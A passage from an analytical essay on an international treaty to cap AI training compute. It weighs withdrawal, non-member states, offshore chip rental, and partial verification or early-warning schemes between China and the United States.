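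A state can also break out lawfully by withdrawing from the treaty. Under the MIRI agreement, other parties may still use force against a state that has left if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which applied even though the country had already left the NPT. Those sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. The agreement requires a departing state to hand over its chips, but a state that leaves because it wants to race is the least likely to comply. The withdrawal clause therefore mainly gives the other parties a clear legal basis for reacting when it refuses, though there is a danger that they will react by leaving too.

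States that never join present a different problem because they have promised nothing. The MIRI agreement would deny them chips and chip-making equipment, encourage its parties to spy on them, and allow the same attacks on them as on a party. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

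A party could also do its forbidden training in another country. Chinese companies already rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which NDTV describes as a hard loophole to close. According to GZERO Media, the November rule targets overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies and adds licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Complete custody of the chips in China and the United States would miss this kind of run unless the host countries joined the treaty or their cloud companies reported their customers.

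### Is partial verification worth having?

Many people in China and the United States assume that only honest parties would obey a cap without verification. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Chinese telecoms expert Ma Jihua says of American calls for a slowdown that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar worry about China. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

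The record of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this view, but a one-sided slowdown may set the honest side back less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that restricting American developers' inputs would use up much of the lead but probably not all of it. This supports a temporary slowdown by the leading country. It does not help China if the secret project is American, and a lead of several months cannot support a cap meant to last for decades.

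There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer from anyone. Qian considers the difficulty more psychological than technical. If that is right, better verification might not persuade American leaders to accept a cap, because they could always suspect that China had an advantage inspectors had not measured.

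Limited monitoring for mutual warning needs less detection, because neither side has to give up its large training runs. War on the Rocks says this makes sense if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from the emergency mobilisation that a discovered secret run might provoke would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. Under those conditions, an undetected site matters less, because the other side's open projects are still moving ahead. However, either side could still build a dangerous model openly.

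Wagman proposes something between a warning and a cap. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more of the work of AI research or a sudden rise in computing use, and on which steps each would slow or pause if they appeared. Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the rational choice, which is the deterrence condition in words.

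Wagman's approach could work without trust, and a temporary pause is easier to accept than a permanent limit. But most of the warning signs, apart from computing use, appear inside companies, where a rival government can see even less than in a data centre. The pause would also have to take effect quickly, and the two governments would probably argue about whether the agreed point had come. The approach therefore needs much the same chip records and access to declared sites as a cap, although it can tolerate larger gaps in them while the measured abilities are still far from dangerous.

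Scher and colleagues argue that nearly all the chips must be located. They reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume that the other was hiding some. They also reject the reply that new production will soon dwarf any hidden stock, since a forbidden run needs a certain number of chips, however many others exist. The arithmetic supports their position when the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the gain from cheating could be decisive. A few dozen hidden H100s could break that cap within a year, and deterring a violation would require near-certain detection.

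Yet they do not claim certainty for their own regime. They say it is hard to predict how well it would work, and that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds under the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A treaty with a 30% chance of missing a secret project would look inadequate compared with complete custody, but a leader who withdrew from it would face rivals training openly with all their chips.
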